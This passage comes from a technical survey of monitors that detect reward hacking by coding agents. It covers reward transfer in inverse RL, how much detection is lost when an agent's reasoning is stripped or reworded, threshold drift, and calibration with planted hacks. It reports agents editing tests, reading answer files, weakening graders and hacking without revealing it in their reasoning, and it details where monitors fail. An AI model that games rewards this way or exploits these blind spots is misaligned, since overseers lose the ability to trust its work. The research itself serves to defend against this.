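Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore split the learned function into a reward that depends only on the current state and a separate term that absorbs the bonus. They keep the first part for use in new environments. Their main theorem says that such a state-only reward remains correct under any dynamics if three conditions hold:

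- The true reward also depends only on the state.
- The learned reward produces optimal behaviour in the training environment.
- All states are linked, directly or through a chain of other states. Two states are directly linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step.

They also prove a converse, that a reward which stays correct under all dynamics must be state-only.

In one test, a simulated four-legged robot learned from demonstrations of running, and the researchers then disabled two of its legs. An agent trained on the learned state-only reward found a new way to crawl forward and scored 130. This was far better than copying the policy learned on the intact robot, which scored −59, but well below training on the true reward, which scored 315.

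The theorem also depends on actions having predictable results. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe an environment with two states, one of which earns a reward of 1. The next state is random whatever the agent does, so the opposite of the true reward explains the expert's behaviour perfectly. In a second environment, actions have a tiny effect on the next state, and the opposite reward still fits almost as well. An agent trained on that reward does badly in environments where its actions have a larger effect. The opposite reward is state-only, and the states are linked as the theorem requires, so those conditions don't guarantee transfer when outcomes are random. Even demonstrations from both environments help little, because the expert behaves almost identically in each.

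Demonstrations from more varied environments can settle which reward is right. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that first cycles through the available environments, then requests demonstrations where they would add the most information about the reward. It learned equally transferable rewards from up to five times fewer demonstrations than the methods it was compared with. Its guarantees assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. By analogy, this suggests training monitors on tasks where competing rules give different verdicts, such as a task that permits test edits.

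For a coding agent, a state-only reward could score the files after each step and ignore the commands, which should help when the agent gets new tools. But it would miss an agent that reads a hidden answer file, because reading leaves the files unchanged.

#### New combinations of familiar parts

*ConTraIRL* (Gui, Doshi and Banerjee, 2026) trains separate encoders for dynamics and goals. One places states with the same dynamics close together whatever the goal, and the other does the same for states with the same goal, whatever the dynamics. Both encoders keep different stages of the behaviour apart. The reward for a state depends on how closely it resembles expert states in both dynamics and goal.

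The held-out tasks combined dynamics and goals that each appeared in training, but never together. For example, the training data showed a simulated robot walking forward with only its back leg working, and doing other things with only its front leg working. The held-out task was to walk forward with only the front leg working.

On four simulated robots, the method reached 93–97% of the expert's return on these new combinations, compared with 89–92% for the best competing method on each robot. With a single encoder for both dynamics and goals, it reached only 27–59% on the three robots tested. But a competing method that also lacks separate encoders reached 89% on the robot where this version reached 27%, so the lack of separation can't fully explain the poor result.

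The method also trains on the target task, normally using 20% of the states from one expert run. On the running robot, cutting that share to 10% reduced its return from 95% of the expert's to 53%, and removing the states entirely reduced it to 4%. The method needs labels for the dynamics, the goal and the stage of the behaviour. These results support separating out the familiar parts of a task when some target data are available, but they do not show that the method transfers to an entirely new task.

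### Comparison with abstracting the text

| Method | Access needed | Main cost | What a person can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstracting the text | The text of the run | Often a language-model call for each run | The abstract record |
| Choosing components by description | The model's activations and labelled source runs | About 200 language-model calls in total for 100 components, then very little per run | A description of each component |
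| Domain-invariant training | The model's weights, labelled source runs and unlabelled target runs | Further training for each target | Mainly test results |

Text abstraction is the only one of these methods that works when a provider doesn't give access to a model's activations or weights. Its records also remain usable when the agent's model changes, whereas a developer who chose components would have to find and describe them again. Choosing components is much cheaper than text abstraction if the agent's model is open and handles many runs.

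The greatest advantage of text abstraction is that a reviewer can see when the record omits the user's permission for an edit. But a component's description doesn't show whether the probe still has that information. Developers can check by comparing the probe's scores on the authorised and unauthorised edits they would use to test an abstraction.

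## What is lost when concrete details are removed

When an abstraction drops the sentence in which a user permitted an edit, no scorer can recover the lost information from the abstracted record. The data-processing inequality, a theorem from information theory, is the formal version of this limit.

### The limit on any scorer

Let $Y$ be the correct label of a run, $X$ the full run, and $Z$ the abstract record of it. The mutual information $I(Y;X)$ measures, in bits, how much reading $X$ reduces uncertainty about $Y$. If $Z$ depends only on $X$, and not on the label or any other outside source, then

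$$I(Y;Z) \le I(Y;X).$$

Processing a run can't add information about its label. The two sides are equal only if $Z$ keeps all the information $X$ has about the label.

Suppose an abstraction turns 100 different runs into the same record, "modifies the grader". In 60 of them nobody authorised the change, and in the other 40 the user asked for it. Before anyone reads a run, the uncertainty about its label is

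$$-0.6\log_2 0.6 - 0.4\log_2 0.4 \approx 0.97 \text{ bits}.$$

The full runs contain the user's request, so reading them removes all 0.97 bits of uncertainty about whether a run is a hack. The abstract record is the same for every run, so it doesn't reduce this uncertainty. A scorer that sees only the abstract record can reach at most 60% accuracy, by calling all 100 runs hacks, and its AUROC is 0.5.

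Adding one field, "user's permission: yes or no", separates the 60 runs from the 40, so a scorer can be right about all of them. But a model has to fill in that field, and if it misreads the request in a tenth of the runs of each kind, the scorer's best possible accuracy is 90%.

The inequality describes an ideal reader, and real scorers are limited. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) therefore defines the information that a given family of predictors $\mathcal V$ can use:

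$$I_{\mathcal V}(X\to Y) = H_{\mathcal V}(Y) - H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X).$$

Here $H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X)$ is the lowest average log loss that any predictor in the family can achieve when it reads $X$, and $H_{\mathcal V}(Y)$ is the lowest without any input. Processing $X$ can increase the usable information. For example, an encrypted message contains its meaning in the ordinary sense, but most readers can use it only after someone decrypts it. *Data Checklist* (2024) points out that this doesn't violate the original inequality, because the processing only makes existing information easier to use.

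Abstraction can also help a monitor that uses a weak scorer, even though it discards most of the run. For example, a user may permit an edit in an early message, and the agent may make it 200 steps later. A small scorer might never connect the two, but a permission field in the record puts them side by side. However, once abstraction has dropped a fact, no scorer that reads only the record can recover it.

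### Removing the agent's reasoning

*Terminal Wrench* shows how much worse a strong judge can perform when one kind of content is removed. The dataset contains 3,632 hacks and 2,352 legitimate runs, with the hacks covering 331 command-line tasks. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 produced the runs, and GPT-5.4 also acted as the judge, rating how suspicious each run was from 0 to 1. Bercovich and colleagues gave the judge the original hacks and two altered versions, one with the reasoning reworded and one with all commentary removed.

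| Version of the hacks | AUROC | TPR at 5% FPR | Average score of the hacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.97 | 82% | 0.96 |
| Reasoning reworded | 0.95 | 62% | 0.91 |
| Reasoning stripped | 0.92 | 44% | 0.82 |

At a 5% false positive rate, the judge catches about 1,600 of the hacks stripped of concrete details, compared with 3,000 of the originals, even though its AUROC is still high at 0.92.

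Rewording reduced detection most for exploits that resemble ordinary work. AUROC fell by 0.04 for trivially simple methods that happen to pass the tests, and by 0.03 for solutions that follow the letter of the specification but not its intent. This makes sense because an agent that replaces a system program leaves evidence in its commands, while one that knowingly submits an inadequate solution may run the same commands as one that believes its solution is adequate. The paper doesn't give the same breakdown for the stripped version.

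The loss also depended on the agent. On stripped runs, the judge's AUROC was 0.95 for GPT-5.4's hacks, 0.93 for Claude's and 0.88 for Gemini's. Bercovich and colleagues suggest that some models' exploits are easier to see in their actions. The judge was also GPT-5.4, so it may have been better at reading runs in its own style. In either case, the amount of detail a record needs may vary by agent.

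The fall from 82% to 44% overstates what the reasoning contributes, because the original version also contains the instruction to hack, which both altered versions leave out. Belenky and colleagues found that a classifier using only word counts from the first two entries of a run reached an AUROC of about 0.97 on the originals, as high as GPT-5.4's when it read the whole run. A fairer estimate is the drop in the share of hacks caught between the reworded and stripped versions, from 62% to 44%.

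*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) also finds monitoring much weaker without the reasoning. It studies looped models, which pass their activations through the same layers several times. In some examples, the final answer became shorter or lost its explanation with more passes, which left less evidence for a monitor that read only the answer. These examples were chosen to illustrate the effect, which doesn't appear in every run.

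Keeping the reasoning doesn't guarantee detection either. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), models trained on faulty rewards often hacked them without any sign of it in their reasoning, and most of the monitors' errors were missed hacks. Replacing GPT-4.1 mini with the much stronger GPT-5.6 Luna as the monitor raised two measures of detection by only 0.09 and 0.12 on average. On one task, the reasoning rarely mentioned the bias the model was exploiting, and the stronger monitor caught no more hacks than the weaker one.

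### Stripping before the test or before training

Belenky and colleagues tested their small encoder as a scorer on text stripped of concrete details, both with and without training it on such text from the start.

| Text used for training | Text used for testing | AUROC | TPR at 5% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Full | 0.947 | 83% |
| Full | Stripped | 0.621 | 9% |
| Stripped | Stripped | 0.763 | 23% |

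The 0.621 result shows how heavily this encoder relies on the reasoning, but not how much information the actions contain, because stripped runs also look unlike anything the encoder saw in training. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) describes the same ambiguity in tests that delete the supposedly important parts of a classifier's input. Accuracy may fall because those parts mattered or because the altered inputs are unfamiliar, and retraining on altered inputs is meant to distinguish the two causes.

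An encoder of this kind can reach 0.763 with actions alone. Retraining recovered 0.14 of the 0.33 lost to stripping, so a good part of the original loss came from unfamiliar input. The remaining loss may be slightly overestimated, since the retrained encoder had about a third fewer training steps.

A developer who plans to abstract every run, in training and in use, needs the retrained figure. The test-time figure matters to someone whose existing monitor may lose access to the reasoning, for example because a provider starts hiding it.

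Neither figure measures all the information in the actions. GPT-5.4 reached 0.92 on hacks stripped of their commentary, compared with 0.763 for the retrained encoder. The comparison isn't exact, because the encoder's test included the harder runs in which the agent was told to hack but earned no reward by doing so, and GPT-5.4 compared the stripped hacks with legitimate runs that still had their commentary. But the gap is wide enough to suggest that a network of 14 million parameters can't use all the information in the actions.

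Retraining can also hide a loss. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (2025) notes that a retrained model can start using redundant features it previously ignored, so its accuracy stays high after an important feature is removed. Suppose that, in the source tasks, users permit test edits only in old repositories. A scorer retrained with the permission removed from its data can do just as well by using the repository's age instead. It will fail on a target task where age no longer predicts permission.

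#### What the actions gave away

The hacks that the retrained encoder caught tended to include commands that search for the task's checker and read its files. The ones it missed mostly listed and read ordinary files, as honest runs do. If anonymisation changes "reads the checker" to "reads FILE_3" and the record doesn't state the file's role, the hacks that were easy to catch start to look like the ones the encoder missed.

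The full-text encoder caught 91% of hacks, but only 64% after Belenky and colleagues deleted the action in each run that most affected its score. Deleting a random action instead hardly changed its AUROC. A summary can therefore describe nearly all of a run accurately and still omit the evidence of a hack.

The same deletion reduced the share that a GPT-5.4 judge detected from 71% to 60%. Belenky and colleagues conclude that the judge and the encoder rely on the same signal, but the evidence is weak. After the researchers deleted five actions, the judge's AUROC was 0.928 whether they had chosen the actions by importance or at random.

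An action-only scorer also seems to add little as a second monitor. In a sample with 167 hacks, the full-text encoder caught 143. The action-only encoder caught seven that the full-text encoder missed, all borderline, but added 43 false alarms.

### Clues that survive rewriting

Rewriting can also miss details it was meant to remove. The reworded runs in *Terminal Wrench* were supposed to contain no explicit reference to hacking, but Belenky and colleagues found that 1,246 of the 3,632 (34.3%) still mentioned the agent's assignment. In some, the agent called itself an authorised member of a "red team", a group that attacks a system to test it. Belenky and colleagues searched for these mentions with a list of phrases and with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and discarded every run that either flagged.

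The 34.3% is approximate. The researchers deliberately tuned the search to flag too much. They calibrated it on 2,378 runs in which the agent had the same instruction but did not earn a reward by hacking, and it flagged only 2 of them. They assumed that such runs rarely mention the assignment and didn't check a sample by hand.

A leftover clue of this kind makes a scorer look better than it is. In these data, an agent that mentions its assignment has nearly always hacked, so a scorer can learn to flag the mention. The clue never appears on a target task where nobody told the agent to hack.

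The data-processing inequality doesn't distinguish clues that will vanish on the next task, such as the leftover mentions, from clues that will last, because mutual information depends on how the labels and text are related in one set of runs. Removing those mentions lowers $I(Y;Z)$ on the source task but may well improve transfer, so a fall in source accuracy after abstraction is not enough reason to reject the abstraction.

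Clues can affect a prompted judge that was not trained on the data. GPT-5.4's median suspicion score was 0.05 for legitimate runs without the instruction to hack, and 0.94 for runs that had the instruction but earned no reward by hacking. Belenky and colleagues attribute the high scores to the adversarial context still visible in the reasoning. Roughly half of the second group were honest solutions. The rest earned no reward, and the judge may have been right to flag some as failed attempts to hack.

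In a more thorough rewrite, Belenky and colleagues had a language model put the reasoning of 30 detected hacks into neutral technical language and leave the commands unchanged. The encoder still caught 23 of the 30, but its average estimated probability of a hack fell from 0.89 to 0.62. The encoder had not been trained on neutral wording, so training it on rewritten runs might recover some of that loss.

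### A small average loss and a large one on mazes

AgentRM, the reward model that chooses among an agent's attempts, depends less on reasoning. Its usual input includes the agent's thoughts, the agent's actions and the observations from the environment. Xia and colleagues removed the thoughts and observations separately and then together. The average below covers all nine tasks and weights each by its number of test problems.

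| Input to the reward model | Average score | Maze |
|---|---|---|
| Thoughts, actions and observations | 61.5 | 80 |
| Without observations | 61.2 | 88 |
| Without thoughts | 61.1 | 84 |
| Without either | 58.3 | 44 |
| No reward model, single attempt | 52.7 | 52 |

Removing both lowered performance by 3.2 points on average. Xia and colleagues conclude that the reward model relies mainly on actions, and that using actions alone would make it faster without much loss.

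That conclusion holds on average but not for every task. On Maze, the score fell from 80 to 44, meaning the agent solved 11 of 25 mazes instead of 20. It solved 13 with a single attempt and no reward model.

Weighting tasks by their number of problems hides much of the loss, because Maze has a large loss but supplies only 25 of the 741 test problems. If each task counts equally, the average loss is 7.0 points. It is 2.0 points on the three source tasks and 9.5 on the six unseen tasks. Excluding Maze lowers the unseen average to 4.1. Some test sets are very small, so these differences are only suggestive, but they point to a risk that the removed text matters more on unseen tasks, where a developer is least able to measure the loss.

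Performance on Maze may have dropped so much because its four actions mean little on their own, though this is a guess that the paper doesn't test. A step to the left may lead towards the exit or into a dead end, depending on where the agent is. The observations give its position, and the thoughts probably repeat it, so either one is enough. With both removed, the reward model has only a list of directions and nothing to show where the agent is. On the shopping task, where removing both didn't hurt performance, an action such as a search already contains words that show whether the agent is looking for the right product.

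If that is right, the thoughts and observations were redundant with each other, so removing one at a time could not have revealed the problem. A developer who tests which fields a record needs should therefore also remove related fields together and check the result for each task.

The contrast with *Terminal Wrench* may arise because the two scorers judge different things. Progress through a task often shows in the actions, but whether an unusual action is a hack can depend on why the agent took it, and the agent's explanation is often in its reasoning.

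### Facts that were never in the trajectory

Some of the facts that decide a label may be missing even before concrete details are removed. In *BenchShield*, Zheng, Di and colleagues (2026) gave a language model the task description, the agent's trajectory and the final result, and asked whether the agent had hacked the reward. The model could not see the files used in grading or the records of where the reward came from. Over three trials per run, its average accuracy was 36.4%. By majority vote, it missed 65% of the hacked runs and flagged 62.5% of the honest ones. These rates are consistent with a sample of 40 runs of each kind.

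Zheng and colleagues conclude that the trajectory alone doesn't carry enough signal. That can't be the whole explanation, because the judge was right only 36% of the time, and guessing would be right about half the time on such a sample. Something in the trajectories or the prompt must have misled it, but the paper doesn't investigate what. The result also conflicts with the judge's high AUROC on *Terminal Wrench*, so it doesn't show that trajectories are useless in general.

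Its account of the missing evidence is more convincing. When Zheng and colleagues looked at what their human annotators had cited, each source answered a different question:

- The trajectory shows what the agent attempted.
- The grader's code shows which attempts could affect the result.
- The outcome record shows whether an attempt reached the reward.
- The task's configuration shows whether the environment gave the agent the opportunity.

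One task asks the agent to group billing records that belong to the same customer. In one run, the agent wrote a program that worked from the supplied data. In another, it found a published copy of the answers and converted it to the required format. Both runs produced a valid file and received the same reward. Someone who sees only the submitted file and the test results can't tell the runs apart, because the file doesn't show where its contents came from.

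BenchShield reduces each run to an abstract record of who controls each resource and a few types of event, such as an agent changing a resource, a file passing to the grader, or the system reading a reward. When an event's meaning is unclear, language models examine selected evidence. In a test on 144 runs, BenchShield gave a verdict on 126 and was right about 121 of them, or 96%. If the 18 runs without a verdict count as failures, the figure is 84%.

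The 96% and the 36% come from different runs, so the gap between them doesn't measure the value of the extra evidence. Many of the honest runs in the larger test just executed the task's reference solution, and the hacked ones replayed known exploits. But the result shows that a record can leave out nearly all the commands and still support accurate verdicts if it contains the right facts.

Event types alone weren't always enough to reveal a violation. One agent had to write a program to generate movements for a simulated robot. The program it submitted also changed the robot model that the grader would use, reducing the robot's masses to almost zero so that nearly any movement would pass. During the run, the agent wrote only to files it was allowed to change, so the sequence of events contained no violation. The evidence was in the submitted program's content and edit history.

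### Details worth keeping

The cases above suggest that an abstract record should keep five kinds of detail. For each kind, the table gives two runs that could look identical if that detail were removed.

| Detail | One run | Another run |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | The user asked for the test edit | Nobody asked for it |
| Role of each object | The agent reads its input data | The agent reads the grader's answers |
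| Order of events | The user approves an edit, then the agent makes it | The agent makes the edit, then the user approves it |
| Quantities | The agent raises a test's tolerance from 0.01 to 0.02 | The agent raises it from 0.01 to 1,000 |
| What reached the grader | The agent forges a result and discards it | The agent forges a result and submits it |

The record should at least state whether the user gave permission. Including the user's own words, with names replaced, is safer because the model that fills in the field may record a question as a request. The record should also state what the permission covers, since a user who allows one test edit has not allowed every test edit.

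A file's role has to be inferred from the task rather than from its name, since the same answer file may be forbidden in one task and supplied as an example in another. A model that assigns roles should be able to label a role "unknown", because the scorer will treat a forced guess as a fact.

The order of events matters throughout a run. In Belenky and colleagues' hacks, the first fifth of the run, when the agent was often inspecting the checker, accounted for 54% of the total effect that individual actions had on the encoder's score. In Zheng and colleagues' corpus, the median first attempt at a hack came 60% of the way through the run, and the median first success came at 76%. A summary of only the opening or the final state would miss part of this sequence. Numbering the events is enough to preserve their order.

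Quantities rarely need to be exact. A consistent placeholder shows that two values are equal, but not that one is a thousand times the other. A short comparison, such as "100,000 times the old tolerance", gives the scorer the relative size it needs without task-specific units.

What reached the grader is the hardest of the five details to recover later. In one theorem-proving run from Zheng and colleagues' corpus, the agent tried to alter a stored build and gave up, and that change never entered its submission. Another change, which switched off part of the proof checker, was in the submission. A list of everything the agent tried would give both changes the same weight. Telling them apart requires the software that runs the agent to save, at the time, the submitted files, the grader's code and the grader's output.

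## Putting a scorer to work on a new task

A monitor can rank a new task's runs well and still be unusable there, because its threshold was set on other tasks. Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* that any strictly increasing change to the scores leaves AUROC the same, no matter how much it changes the number of alarms.

False alarms matter a great deal when misbehaviour is rare, because they can far outnumber real ones. In 100,000 runs that include 100 hacks, a monitor that catches 83% of hacks and wrongly flags 5% of good runs will catch 83 hacks and raise 4,995 false alarms, so about one alarm in 61 is real. If its false positive rate rises to 15% on a new task and it still catches 83 hacks, it will raise 14,985 false alarms, and about one alarm in 182 will be real. At five minutes per alarm, review time grows from about 420 hours to about 1,260.

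### How far thresholds drift

Drift of that size is realistic. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (*Beyond AUROC*, 2026) tested detectors of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. They set each threshold to flag 5% of the harmless prompts in Dolly, a curated set of instructions, and then applied it to harmless prompts from real users. One detector, MTK, flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of these, depending on the language model. On a second collection of real prompts, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model flagged more than 5%.

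MTK flagged fewer harmless prompts when its threshold came from 200 real ones instead of 200 Dolly prompts, so the small sample doesn't explain the drift. Part of the cause may be that MTK also used other Dolly prompts as examples of harmless text, which gave Dolly prompts unusually low scores. For the same reason, clean runs of the source tasks are a poor basis for a threshold.

A change in prompt length alone can make a threshold unreliable. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes at Google DeepMind to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes on short prompts, then tested them on prompts often over 900,000 tokens long. One probe's false positive rate was 1.1% on short harmless prompts and 82% on long ones. This probe adds up the highest token scores it finds, so a longer prompt gives it more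 chances to find a high one. If each harmless token had a one-in-a-million chance of triggering a false alarm, a prompt of 10,000 tokens would trigger one 1% of the time and a prompt of 900,000 tokens 59% of the time.

A probe that averaged over all tokens had the opposite problem. It missed 14% of short attacks and 99% of long ones, probably because one harmful request barely changes the average of a very long prompt. Taking the highest average over any ten consecutive tokens worked much better, with 1.2% false positives and 3% misses on long prompts. The length of agents' runs also varies by task, so developers should check whether a monitor's score rises or falls with length.

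Thresholds can also turn out too high, so that a scorer flags less than intended. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, set two of Anthropic's jailbreak defences to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of real conversations. On production traffic, the defences refused 0.073% and 0.038%. Users would welcome fewer refusals, but a threshold that is too high may also let more attacks through, and the refusal rate doesn't measure that.

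### Five steps for a new task

1. Run the scorer on trajectories from the new task that someone has checked and found good.
2. Reset the threshold so that it flags an acceptable share of them.
3. Label a small sample of the task's ordinary runs, and add some hacks planted on purpose.
4. Compare the results with those from the tasks held out of training.
5. Decide whether to use the scorer, adapt it or withhold it.

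The known-good runs should resemble the runs the monitor will face. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) takes them from models that had not yet had the training that rewarded hacking. It sets each monitor's threshold at a 2% false positive rate, using 187 runs that passed one coding benchmark and 596 that passed another. Replaying a task's reference solution is easier, but such a run has none of the false starts of real work. It may therefore score too low and lead to a threshold that flags too many honest runs.

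#### How many clean runs a 1% rate needs

A hundred clean runs are too few to establish a 1% false positive rate. A monitor with that rate would raise no false alarms on them 37% of the time, and one with a 3% rate would raise none 5% of the time.

If the monitor flags none of $n$ independent clean runs, developers can be 95% confident that its rate is below 1% once $0.99^n$ is less than 0.05, which takes 299 runs. The same calculation gives 59 runs for a 5% limit and 29 for a 10% limit, the minimums that *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) uses for monitors of agents. Measuring a rate of about 1% to within half a percentage point takes more, roughly

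$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.01 \times 0.99}{0.005^2} \approx 1{,}500.$$

These counts assume independent runs, but repeated runs of one task are not independent. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* therefore counts distinct templates for the user's goal. One of its datasets had only 23 clean templates, too few to support even a 10% limit.

#### What conformal calibration guarantees

Conformal calibration is a simple rule for setting the threshold. To flag at most a share $\alpha$ of good runs, a developer sorts the scores of $n$ clean runs from lowest to highest and uses as the threshold the score in position

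$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil.$$

With 199 clean runs and $\alpha = 5\%$, $k$ is 190. A new clean run is equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the combined ranking, and it sets off an alarm only if it ranks in the top ten, which happens 5% of the time. This holds whatever the shape of the score distribution. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (2026) sets its threshold similarly, using runs in which the agents were not colluding.

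The 5% is an average over all the sets of clean runs that the developer might have drawn. For any one set, the true rate follows a Beta distribution, as *FARE* (2026) derives for a detector of substituted image generators. With 199 clean runs, the true rate will usually be between 2.4% and 8.4%. With 999 clean runs and a 1% target, it will usually be between 0.5% and 1.7%, or about 500 to 1,700 false alarms in 100,000 runs. The spread was similar on real data in *Detection-Efficient Watermarking for Vision--Language Agents via Risk-Constrained Strength Allocation* (2026), where a 5% target gave rates from 2.4% to 8.6% over 20 random splits of the same data.

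The guarantee also assumes exchangeability, which means a future clean run is no more likely to score high than the calibration runs were. A new task, a new agent or longer runs can break this assumption. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, a threshold meant to keep false positives below 10% flagged 18.7% of the clean test cases on AgentDojo, a benchmark for tool-using agents. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, there would have been about a 0.2% chance of a result that bad.

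Hacks that reviewers mistake for clean runs can push the threshold too high. If 2% of the "clean" runs are really hacks with very high scores, a threshold set for a 1% false-alarm rate will fall among the hacks' scores, and the monitor will miss many hacks. Even with perfect labels, conformal calibration limits only the false-alarm rate and does not guarantee that the monitor will catch any given share of hacks.

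### Labelling a sample and deciding

A random sample can't measure that share when hacks are rare. In the example with 100 hacks in 100,000 runs, 300 random runs would probably contain none. If a reviewer reads 300 unflagged runs and finds no hack, the hack rate among unflagged runs is probably below 1%, but 1% of those 95,000 runs would be 950 hacks, and the monitor actually missed 17.

A developer can solve much of this problem by planting hacks, which means having an agent exploit the new task in known ways, and counting how many of those runs the monitor flags. If the monitor catches 25 of 30, its true catch rate on such hacks is probably between 66% and 93%, which is consistent with a catch rate of about 80% on held-out tasks. If it catches 12 of 30, the range is 25% to 58%, and the held-out estimate doesn't apply to this task. Planted hacks may be more obvious than natural ones, so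 a high catch rate is weaker evidence than a low one.

The planted hacks need to include every kind of hack that matters. When Tehabsim and colleagues reset MTK's threshold using real users' prompts, false positives returned to about 5%, but some attacks got through almost every time. On Llama-2, MTK had an AUROC of 0.94 for one kind of attack but caught only 11% of those attacks. Nearly all of them scored just below the threshold, and a threshold that allowed 7.6% false positives instead of 5.4% would have caught every one.

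| Result on the new task | Decision |
|---|---|
| The monitor catches planted hacks about as often as on held-out tasks, and reviewers can handle the alarms | Use it with the new threshold |
| It catches most kinds of hack but misses one | Adapt it, then repeat the test on every kind |
| Planted hacks score no higher than good runs | Withhold it, and use human review or another monitor |

Adapting a monitor to one kind of misbehaviour can make it worse at detecting others. Tehabsim and colleagues took one group of MTK's malicious examples and replaced a third of it with examples resembling an attack that MTK had missed. On Llama-3, detection of that attack rose from 0.2% to 100%, but the average detection rate for the other eleven kinds fell from 79% to 73%. On Mistral, the same change lowered the average for the other kinds from 47% to 10%, and detection of the targeted attack also fell.

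If people will read the scores as probabilities, a few labels from the new task can help correct them. Afrin and Shihab tested language models that estimate the probability that an answer is correct. They used eight kinds of task, and applied corrections fitted on one kind to another. Temperature scaling divides a score's log-odds by a constant $T$, so with $T=2$ an overconfident 0.90 becomes 0.75. When it was fitted on 16 labelled answers from the new task, it made the probabilities worse in 9% of cases. Platt scaling, which has two constants, made them worse in 34% of cases when it was fitted on another task.

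That comparison overstates the value of the new labels, because temperature scaling fitted on another task did harm in only 13% of cases. Each test also used only 24 answers. But Afrin and Shihab prove that no method can guarantee good calibration from unlabelled target data alone without further assumptions. Two tasks can produce the same inputs and scores while 25% of the answers are correct in one and 75% in the other. A method that uses no labels from either task must give both the same probability, so it will be wrong by at least 25 percentage points on one of them.

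### Comparing a run with its peers

A judge that reads only one run may not know what is normal for the task, but other runs of the same task can supply that context. For example, an agent's edit to a test stands out if nine other agents fixed the program instead. If all ten edited the test, the task may have required it.

*Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) tests whether judges detect reward hacks better when they see several trajectories together. Its benchmark, TRACE, covers 54 categories of exploit and has 517 trajectories, 249 of them without a hack. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the trajectories, and three software engineers checked them. Six language models judged each trajectory alone or in a group of five or ten.

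GPT-5.2 did best, and its detection score rose from 45% on single runs to 63% on groups of runs. The score is a macro F1, which averages performance on hacked and good runs, so it isn't the share of hacks caught. Claude Opus 4.5 gained the most, 34 points. On single runs it had raised no false alarms but missed most of the hacks, so some of its gain may come from flagging runs more readily in general. The groups also appear to mix separate scenarios instead of repeated attempts at one task. The gain may therefore come from seeing ordinary work of any kind, and grouping runs from the same task could help more.

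The judges had more trouble identifying exploits that depend on meaning than those visible in the code's structure. Their scores for naming the right category were 0.6 to 0.95 for edited tests and similar exploits, but 0 to 0.4 for categories such as leaked information and manipulated style. The judges had not seen the list of categories, so some of the low scores may reflect vague categories rather than missed hacks. They also cleared some hacked runs because the user in the transcript had accepted the work, even when the user had plainly not noticed the hack.

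Comparing a run with others in its group works badly when most of them share the same fault. In TRACE, all the models got better at naming exploits as the share of good runs in a group rose from 25% to 90%. Real groups can be worse than TRACE's, because one agent tends to find the same loophole repeatedly. When training didn't penalise shortcuts, Jiang and colleagues' agent cheated in most of its passing solutions, so an honest solution would have looked unusual. Developers can reduce this risk by putting a known-good run in every group and by also scoring each run alone.

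### Signs that transfer has failed

The share of all runs that set off an alarm is the easiest thing to monitor. In the example with 100 hacks in 100,000 runs, it should be about 5.1%. If it rises to 15%, either the threshold has drifted or hacks have become much more common, and reading 20 of the flagged runs will usually show which. If the false positive rate hasn't changed, hacks would have to make up about 13% of runs to produce that many alarms, and about 14 of the 20 flagged runs would be real hacks. If only the threshold has drifted, probably none of the 20 would be.

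A falling alarm rate is harder to interpret. Wong and colleagues describe a training run in which a probe's penalty fully suppressed hacking, so every alarm was false. Over 400 training steps, the alarm rate fell almost to zero because the model's activations drifted in a direction the probe scored lower. If hacking had begun later, the probe might have missed it. Developers should therefore rescore the planted hacks with the current model's activations whenever the model changes.

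Moving a probe to a different model is a larger change. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), probes caught 82% of the harmful cases in one dataset at a 10% false positive rate when they stayed on the same model. They caught 55% after moving to another model, and 64% when the researchers also used the source models to calibrate the move. AUROC fell by less, so using it alone would have understated the drop in detection.

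Other warning signs include alarms that come mostly from the longest runs or from one tool, and a hack rate that differs greatly between two monitors of different designs. These are reasons to label more runs, but they can't establish whether the scorer works on the new task. In Afrin and Shihab's tests, the error on 16 labelled answers from the new task was the only reliable predictor of how badly a correction would transfer. Neither the change in score distribution nor the difference in accuracy between tasks predicted this reliably.

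### Abstaining and escalating

A scorer can also give no score when an input is too unfamiliar. Nearly every run of a new task looks unfamiliar, so developers need to use known-good runs to reset this limit too. Otherwise, the scorer could leave almost every run of the new task unscored.

*Benchmarking candidate coverage and rejection policy transfer in typed decision models* (2026) shows how much such limits can vary. Its models either assign a text to one of the categories offered or reject the text as fitting none of them. The researchers set each rejection threshold to reject at most 5% of the calibration texts that had a correct category. For one model, the threshold was 0.06 on encyclopaedia entries and 0.98 on texts about emotions. The model caught 99% of the encyclopaedia entries it should have rejected, but only 12.5% of the texts about emotions it should have rejected.

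Abstaining is useful only if something better then judges the run. In a cascade, a scorer that needs little compute handles the clear cases and passes the rest to one that needs more. Kramár and colleagues use a probe with two thresholds. The probe clears prompts that score below the lower threshold, flags those above the upper one, and sends those in between to a language model. Passing 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave fewer errors than either the probe or Gemini alone, though the uncertainty was large.

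In Anthropic's system, the probe passes some exchanges to a classifier, and a weighted average of their two scores determines the outcome, so the probe never refuses anything alone. Cunningham and colleagues ran the system on live traffic for a month without acting on its verdicts. The probe passed on about 5.5% of traffic, and the complete system flagged 0.05%. Combining a probe with a text classifier worked better than combining two text classifiers, partly because the probe and the classifier had fewer errors in common.

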